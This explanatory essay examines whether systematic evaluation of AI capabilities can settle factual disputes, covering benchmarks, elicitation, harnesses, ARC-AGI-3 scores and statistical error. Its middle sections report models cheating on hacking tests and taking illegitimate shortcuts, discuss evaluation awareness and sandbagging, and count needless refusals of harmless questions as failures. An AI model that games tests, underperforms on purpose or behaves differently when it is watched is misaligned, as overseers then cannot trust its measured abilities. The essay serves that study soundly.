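# Can Systematic Evaluation of What AI Models Can and Cannot Do Give AI Debate a Shared Factual Basis?

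## Why do people want AI debate to rest on shared facts about what models can do?

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of AI models to find out what they do and what they can do. Developers test their models before releasing them, some governments run institutes that test them again, and academics publish thousands of papers a year on how well models perform in medicine, law or programming. Many people who argue about AI hope that this testing can also supply facts about current models that all sides would accept, whatever else they disagree about.

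Most of the models in AI debate are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini belong to the same class. This breadth makes them harder to describe than a program that only plays chess. GPT-3 did a passable job on many tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it, and people could find out which ones only by testing it.

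The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Wang and colleagues' *SuperGLUE* (2019) is a typical early benchmark, with eight tasks that test understanding of English. One task pairs a short passage with a yes/no question that somebody typed into Google. Another, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. Each task is scored separately, usually by the percentage of right answers, and the overall score is the plain average because the designers had no fair way to weight one task against another.

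When SuperGLUE came out, BERT scored 69.0 on it. The benchmark's designers estimated human performance at 89.8, and a rule that always gives the most frequent answer scored 47.1. Anyone who saw only BERT's score would not know that a program could get 47 without understanding any English.

### The demand for shared facts

In 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the first meeting of a new international scientific panel on AI that its work would help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts". He added that fear takes hold quickly when facts are missing or distorted (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). When the UN (2026) released the panel's preliminary report in July, it again described the work as an effort to build a shared understanding. Companies use similar language. In *Research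 acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people can govern highly capable AI democratically only through an informed public debate about its capabilities, risks and safeguards.

Competing claims about AI are often slogans. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects several. Some understate the technology ("just autocomplete", "stochastic parrots"), and others overstate it by calling it a nascent mind. Most start from something true. Developers do train the underlying model to predict the next word or word fragment, and models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Lin argues that people go wrong when they mistake one such feature for the whole system, forgetting, for example, that a finished product adds further training, search and other software tools to that predictor. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks a given system performs reliably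 and under what conditions, which is what evaluations are meant to establish.

### Four kinds of dispute

People arguing about AI and accountants may disagree about four different things. The first is whether a current model can close a small firm's monthly books without serious errors. The second is whether models will do the whole job in three years. The third is the effects, since firms with cheaper accounting might employ fewer accountants or might buy more accounting. The fourth is what governments should do. People can agree on the earlier questions and still disagree on the later ones.

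Tests directly measure only what models do now. Forecasters can extend past results into the future, but they have to make an assumption about whether the trend will hold. AI's effects depend on firms, laws and customers as much as on models, and test scores can't settle what ought to be done.

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to measure how much of the actual argument about AI risk concerns present facts. They used several language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The models broke each guest's opinions about AI risk into chains of premises, which were sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for the root disagreements, those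 that would remain if the pair resolved all the others.

On whether AI threatens human existence, 19.0% of the roots of disagreement concerned facts, 40.1% concerned causes and 25.7% concerned forecasts. On jobs, only 7.5% concerned facts and nearly half concerned forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the disruption will correct itself without deliberate policy.

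These figures come from the guests of one podcast, and language models did the sorting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. If anything, they overstate how much testing could settle, because the factual category includes claims about history as well as claims about models. For example, one factual dispute that Koçak and colleagues list is whether past technologies' record of producing countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery, which no benchmark could answer. Two people who watch a model solve the same problem may also disagree over whether to call it reasoning, because they define the word differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone may not resolve its disputes over forecasts.

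Agreement on what models can do would not settle most of the AI debate. People still have reason to want it, because errors about what models can do now lead to errors in their other judgments about AI. Someone who believes that models cannot read a contract will forecast badly and prepare for the wrong effects.

### Bowman on the dangers of understatement

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, made this case early and in detail. By 2021, researchers working on language often warned about AI hype. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that his colleagues had overcorrected, and that many now made false or misleading statements about the limits of the best systems. He called this underclaiming, and said researchers should demand the same evidence for a claim of failure as for a claim of success.

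His leading example is an experiment from Jia and Liang's 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. The benchmark SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When they added that a quarterback named Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system that had correctly named Elway as the 38-year-old changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36. People's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when one such sentence, picked at random, was added.

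Bowman agreed that the result was sound but objected to the papers that kept citing it. An award-winning 2020 paper used it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although by then researchers had a new way of building language models, which was to train them on large amounts of general text before any particular task. Bowman compared the best system from the original experiment with two later ones that other researchers had tested with the same attack.

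| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | One random distracting sentence | Most damaging of several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In the harshest version, the shortfall from a perfect score dropped from 61 points to 31 in two years, so the weakness had shrunk by about half before the papers presented it as current.

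Bowman then looked at analysis papers, which probe a model for its limits. He drew a random sample of ten papers on newer-type models from one major 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. He acknowledged that careful analysis takes time, and that researchers have reason to keep studying a model in which others have already found an effect. Still, anyone who surveys this literature ends up comparing the successes of this year's models with the failures of models from three years ago.

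Bowman reports that BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd pronoun test. It scored 64.3%, compared with 65.1% for always giving the more frequent answer. DeBERTa, a 2020 model that researchers could run with almost the same code, scored 96%. The five papers that examined only BERT could have added DeBERTa with little extra work.

Bowman found the same problem in two other places. In a much-cited argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under that definition, but objects to papers that cite it as a finding about how well models perform. He also objects to the way people quote scores from test sets built only from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero however able it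 is, and similar models will also do badly.

Bowman was also concerned about hype, which he thought was worst in company publicity and the press but present in research too. He cited a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation and, in his view, severely overstated the result. But he denied that understatement is the safe way to err. One reason is that it can make it harder to address harm that systems already do. Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that is biased against some applicants. A critic who tells the company that the model does not understand language will lose its attention, because the company can see that the model works well enough for its purposes, and it may then ignore the accurate complaint about bias. His other reason is that if models are on the way to disrupting education, medicine and law, or to something worse, people who underestimate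 them will start preparing too late.

He picked the misleading citations by hand, and ten papers are a small sample, so he showed that the practice occurred in respected work, but not how common it was. As a modest remedy, he proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

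### The delay since then

The models in Bowman's examples are obsolete, but the delay he described matters more now that developers replace their models every few months. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. The newest model in each was typically 15.6 months old on publication, about half the delay in Bowman's sample. Yet of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. In medicine, the delay grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026). Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind, mainly because 62% of them tested a line of models that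 its developer had stopped updating.

A model's age is only a rough guide to its ability, since a new model can be weak. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured how far the models tested in papers trailed the best available in ability. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on this scale, the best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing. That gap is somewhat larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not say when testing took place, so the figure relies largely on estimated dates. In the 746 that do, the gap was 3.52 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it was positive under every set of assumptions they tried, and it widened from year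 to year. About half of the abstracts they audited nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

One of their results complicates Bowman's account. Papers with negative conclusions did not test weaker models than papers with positive ones, so relying on old evidence is common across the literature, not just among sceptics. Old evidence still makes negative conclusions less reliable than positive ones, because a model's successors can usually do what it could, and the next release may succeed where it failed.

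### When a result can serve both sides

A test result can serve as common ground only if the side it counts against can check it. Published papers seldom allow this. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read and whose important settings they could identify, about 1% reported all of those settings. Company figures can be even harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". To support its claim that research had sped up, it cited internal usage records and an AI classifier's judgements of whether its agents had succeeded. OpenAI published its methods and called them preliminary, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

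The result also has to bear on the claim in dispute, so a benchmark's construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it is named after, matters a great deal. DeBERTa's 96% on the Winograd test shows that it could resolve the test's pronouns, but not whether it had the common sense the test was meant to require. Even a perfectly valid test would not resolve the dispute between Altman and Dalio, which is not about what models can do.

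A shared factual basis also depends on whether people accept results they dislike. Official efforts such as the International AI Safety Report try to win that acceptance by having experts with differing views support one text, but a good experiment can also win it. Jia and Liang released their code and data so that anybody could repeat the attack, which left researchers whose systems had failed it with little basis for objecting. According to Bowman, the field lowered its expectations and began a wave of further analysis. Writers later misapplied the result to systems that Jia and Liang had never tested.

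## What does it take to say that a model can or cannot do something?

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, rather than what it usually does. Likewise, a pianist can play a sonata even when she isn't playing it, and even if she sometimes gets it wrong. The distinction is harder to make for language models because a small change in the wording of a request can turn failure into success. Even so, people who argue about AI often rely on a screenshot of a single answer.

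The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They explain why each part of the proposal is needed using the example of Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Handing Kevin one vase would be a poor test. He might guess right without having the skill, or have the skill and get it wrong because the room is dark. Giving him many vases in good light deals with both problems, but he could still get a perfect score for the wrong reason. He might have seen the same vases before, with their labels, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn. Models also get answers right for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4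 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its right answers on that set were weak evidence that it could work out causes.

Their full definition is meant to exclude such cases. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The conditions include the prompt, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and any software around it.

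### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do a task when it is directed at that task, without implying that it makes an effort or has intentions. They propose testing this by changing parts of the question. If the model is trying to do the task, its output should change when the part that matters changes, and stay the same when only a part that doesn't matter changes.

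Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question. It will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it is only repeating a number, and its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add. But a model that answers 56 however the question is worded, and 57 when 23 becomes 24, is trying to add and failing, so its wrong answers are evidence that it cannot add.

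People often confuse a chatbot's refusal to do something with an inability to do it. Developers train chatbots not to produce hate speech, for example, but Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly makes models try less often and leaves the ability in place. Some prompts still elicit hate speech, and a little further training can undo the refusals. Similarly, a content filter can stop a product from showing text that the model inside it is able to produce.

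The definition is a problem for cases where a model has been trained so well to avoid hate speech that no prompt could ever get it to try producing any. Most people would say that such a model can't produce hate speech, but the definition seems to imply that it can, since it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest amending the definition to require that some action likely to lead to success be practically available to the model.

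The behavioural test also has limits. In translation, almost any change to the source text changes the right answer, so there are few irrelevant changes to try. If genuine understanding and a good imitation produce the same outputs under all conditions, no test of outputs can distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin think researchers may then have to look at the computation inside the model.

### One success in five, or five in a row

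The definition uses the word "reliably" without specifying how reliable a model has to be, which depends on the task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts. It then has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁵) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (0.8⁵).

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in a row |
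|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 77.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95.1% |

A mathematician who can check proofs by computer might be satisfied with the 80% model, since she can ask for five proofs and discard the bad ones. An accountant who wants it to close a firm's monthly books, with nobody checking them, would have only a 7% chance of getting through a year without a bad month. The mathematician will say the model can do the task and the accountant will say it can't, although they agree on all the facts. The mathematician's answer also depends on having the checker, because five answers that probably include a right one are of little use if nobody can tell which it is.

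Attempts are often not independent, though. A model could also score 80% by always getting the same four out of five questions right and always missing the fifth, in which case asking again would not help. Telling these cases apart requires asking the model each question several times.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. The Google researchers started from elementary mistakes by leading models that people had posted on social media, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure by a top model would look absurd. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter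 of each word in a neon sign.

Each original question has three variants that test the same skill but might change the names or the layout. This makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Four people tried each original question with no more than pen and paper, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them solved. On the remaining questions, 91% of people's answers were right, and a typical question took about a minute.

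Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers estimated what they call the ceiling and the floor of each model. The ceiling is the chance that at least one answer is right when the model tries each of the four questions in a family four times. The floor is the chance that all sixteen answers are right. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Single try | Ceiling | Floor |
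|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their floors averaged 86%. Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the floor, because the floor counts a family as failed if even one of sixteen answers is wrong.

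Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. A model that couldn't count objects in pictures should tend to fail all four questions in a counting family, but the top twelve models were only slightly more likely to fail a question if they had failed another in the same family.

The ceiling is a lenient standard, however, because a model reaches it by solving one question in a family, even if it misses the other three every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a given question right at least once in four tries, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It was therefore almost perfectly consistent, and nearly all of its shortfall came from a few questions that it kept getting wrong. "Cannot" describes its performance on those questions better than "unreliable" does. GPT-6 Luna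 was much more erratic, with 85.4% and 60.9% on the same measures. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and the rest from questions that it sometimes missed.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low reduced its floor by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. People showed the opposite pattern to the models and were most accurate on the visual questions.

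The researchers picked questions that models had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how leading models do on everyday questions. There is also no human figure to compare it with, because each person tried only the original questions, and only once. The best models beat the people on a single try. A person who gets 91% of such questions right and slips at random will get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time.

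The researchers also had to decide whether to count refusals as failures. Kelly and colleagues do, because a model shouldn't refuse a harmless question about mugs. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and counting those refusals lowered its floor from 67.4% to 63.0%. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a refusal is not an attempt, so an evaluator would leave it out. It makes sense to count refusals when deciding whether to use the model, but not when asking what it is able to do.

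### Why success proves more than failure

One sound success proves that a model can do a task at least sometimes, however many earlier attempts failed. Someone who doubted that AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis has to concede after a single computer-checked proof, such as the one from November 2026 that Kelly and colleagues cite.

A success is good evidence of a skill only if the model used that skill to achieve it. A right answer to a multiple-choice question may be luck, and a model may have seen the answer in training or broken the rules of the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to find a hidden "flag". *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models took banned shortcuts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs. Some searched the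 web for the answer. An evaluator who checked only whether a model had found the flag could have credited it with a skill it hadn't used.

A failure has more possible explanations, and one is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change scores a great deal. On Humanity's First Exam, the floor of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was 8.0% with no written reasoning and 44.7% with a lot of it. Anyone who tested it only without written reasoning would have badly underestimated it. A poor harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can also make a model look less capable than it is.

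Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve this. Harding and Sharadin point out that a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so they would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best. To rule out prompts that give the answer away, they would count only the outputs that pass the test for trying.

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that got the physics right would have been marked wrong. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, so a model's failure on it is no evidence about the model's hacking skill.

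### Models that recognise a test

A model might also fail because it is holding back. Evaluators worry about this more now that models often recognise that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of the runs of one test.

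A model can recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the direction of that effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

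A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Both studies measure behaviour rather than capability, but they give reason to doubt that a model acts the same way in and out of a test.

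Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, by the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old and concerns earlier models, so it is weak reassurance about current ones. In December 2025, AISI also published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

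### What would support a "cannot"

A claim that a model lacks a capability is hard to prove, but it can have more or less evidence behind it, like any other claim that something doesn't exist. Any failure might be due to a bad prompt or to sandbagging. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model is incapable only if no set of conditions would bring the capability out, and nobody can try them all.

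The number of attempts affects how strongly repeated failure suggests that a model cannot do a task. A model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of 14%, since a model with that rate would fail 20 straight attempts about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, a model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 3%. Even 3% can be important where successes are easy to recognise, because someone who makes 100 attempts at that rate will probably succeed at least once.

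More attempts with the same bad prompt won't help much, so evaluators also have to vary the conditions. They can try several prompts, allow plenty of reasoning and supply the tools a person would use. They should check that the task has a correct answer and that the model's outputs are attempts to do the task. They can also train the model a little on similar tasks. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of training produces success, the model probably had the ability already. If the model still fails after all this, a bad prompt is a much less plausible explanation.

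One family of questions in Humanity's First Exam comes fairly close to this standard. It tests spatial reasoning, and the researchers had checked that its questions were clear. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants accounted for 11 wrong answers in total. This is good evidence that most of these models could not reliably answer that one question without tools. It is much weaker evidence that they lack spatial reasoning, since they nearly always answered the three similar questions correctly.

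## How is an evaluation built?

Building an evaluation involves a series of choices, most of which can change the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. It is a useful example because the foundation documented most of its choices, and because the same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on it in September 2026.

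### From an ability to a set of games

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is too vague to score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore counts the moves players need to finish a level the first time they play it. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. If the designers had counted time or money instead, models might have compared quite differently with people.

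Each game appears as a grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Staff invented the games and avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", to exclude language and learned knowledge. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also had a program play at random for a million steps to check that luck alone could not beat any level after the first, which is an easy tutorial.

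The public can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for its official tests and another 55 for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays them. Keeping games secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also splits the games into sets that differ in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the same official conditions.

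### The human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks the model is given. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they were given. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A model that matches the baseline gets full credit for the level, and one that takes twice as many moves gets a quarter, because the penalty is quadratic. Later levels count more toward the score.

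The foundation first used the second-best player as its baseline, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that good players failed to meet. It switched to the median and slightly relaxed a cap on credit for each level. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a point.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Staff revised or dropped any game that proved too hard. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the benchmark's own scale. A model that scores 50% is therefore well short of the human baseline but about level with the average tester.

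### The same conditions for every model

Before 2022, developers often tested their language models on different benchmarks, so nobody could compare the results. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Tony Lee and colleagues at Stanford University tried to fix this with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM. They found that the average model had previously been run on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and that some prominent models had no test in common. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised that average to 96%. Besides accuracy, they measured properties such as whether a model's confidence matched its success rate and how often it produced toxic text.

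HELM made scores much easier to compare, but its researchers also found that results depended on how they laid out the prompt.

The set-up matters even more for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. The harness supplies those tools and determines how much an agent can still access of its earlier work. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model.

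The budget for each task also affects the score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed and changed only the harness, which lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from the model running out of time. The computer's memory can affect the result too. When Anthropic changed only the computing resources available to a Claude model, the model succeeded more often with more resources to spare, because a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

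ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the engineers around it. It had reason to worry about specially built harnesses, since The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on one game but 0% on another.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its staff could not see why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps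 the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" that uses these settings. These are some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

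| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different one, but the comparison spread without the footnote. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large lead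 over the other two models.

Opus 5 can also do better than its 30.2%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 solved every level of 25 games when it could search its game history and write and run programs. A single percentage therefore means little without the conditions of the test. The result does not show that Opus 5 and Astra are equally capable, because these were apparently the public games and Astra had no such tools in the runs above.

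The standard harness tests how well models perform with only the notes they choose to keep, and the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, so neither is the one correct harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

Other scores published that week had the same problem. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the launch tables of four companies and found that they had taken many of their rivals' scores from other sources. On AutomationBench, a test of office work across several apps, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie thinks a gap this large must come partly from differences in the version of the test, the harness, the budget or the scoring.

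### Grading the answers

ARC-AGI-3 needs no separate grader, since each game registers when a player has won. Many question benchmarks have an answer key, and programming benchmarks usually run tests on the model's code. These automatic methods are cheap and consistent, but they repeat any mistake the designers made. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they corrected these defects, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. The defects would therefore have mattered little to someone picking the best agent, but could have badly misled someone judging what agents cannot do.

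A business report or a legal memo has no single right answer. Experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another model as the judge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, does this for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is meant to reduce bias towards any one model family. The choice of judge can still affect scores, which rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August.

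The rule for partial credit can matter even more. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model passes a task only if it meets all of its criteria. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about half of the tasks, but would score 95% if the test gave credit for each criterion met.

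### The margin of error

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. It would have scored slightly differently on another 500 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate this sampling error. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

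If a second model scores 82%, its lead is also uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about √(1.8² + 1.7²), or 2.5 points, so the interval for the lead runs from about −3 to +7 points. The second model may be no better than the first, or may be worse. If we compare only overall scores, we would need about 3,000 questions to distinguish a two-point lead from chance.

It is better to compare the models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better, so what matters is how often they differ. All three cases below have the same scores of 82% and 80%:

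| Only the leader was right | Only the other model was right | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 questions | 5 questions | 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| 25 questions | 15 questions | −0.5 to 4.5 points |
| 75 questions | 65 questions | −2.6 to 6.6 points |

The lead is probably real in the first case but could easily be chance in the other two. Miller recommends this method because models tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. But it requires each model's answer to each question, and a launch table gives only the totals.

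Related questions make a score less certain than the formula suggests. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Asking each question several times reduces the variance, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

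Agent benchmarks usually have far fewer tasks. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, has 113, according to the developer blog Tenten. Four companies reported DeepSWE scores at the September launches: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With one attempt at each task, the standard error is about 4 points, and the interval extends about 8 points either side of each score. From these scores alone, nobody could say which of the top three was best, or be confident that Fable 5.1 was really behind.

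Standard errors account only for random variation in which questions were chosen and how the model happened to answer them, not for the choice of harness. Astra played the same 55 games in both of its ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the selection of games cannot explain the 37-point gap.

### What different kinds of evaluation can show

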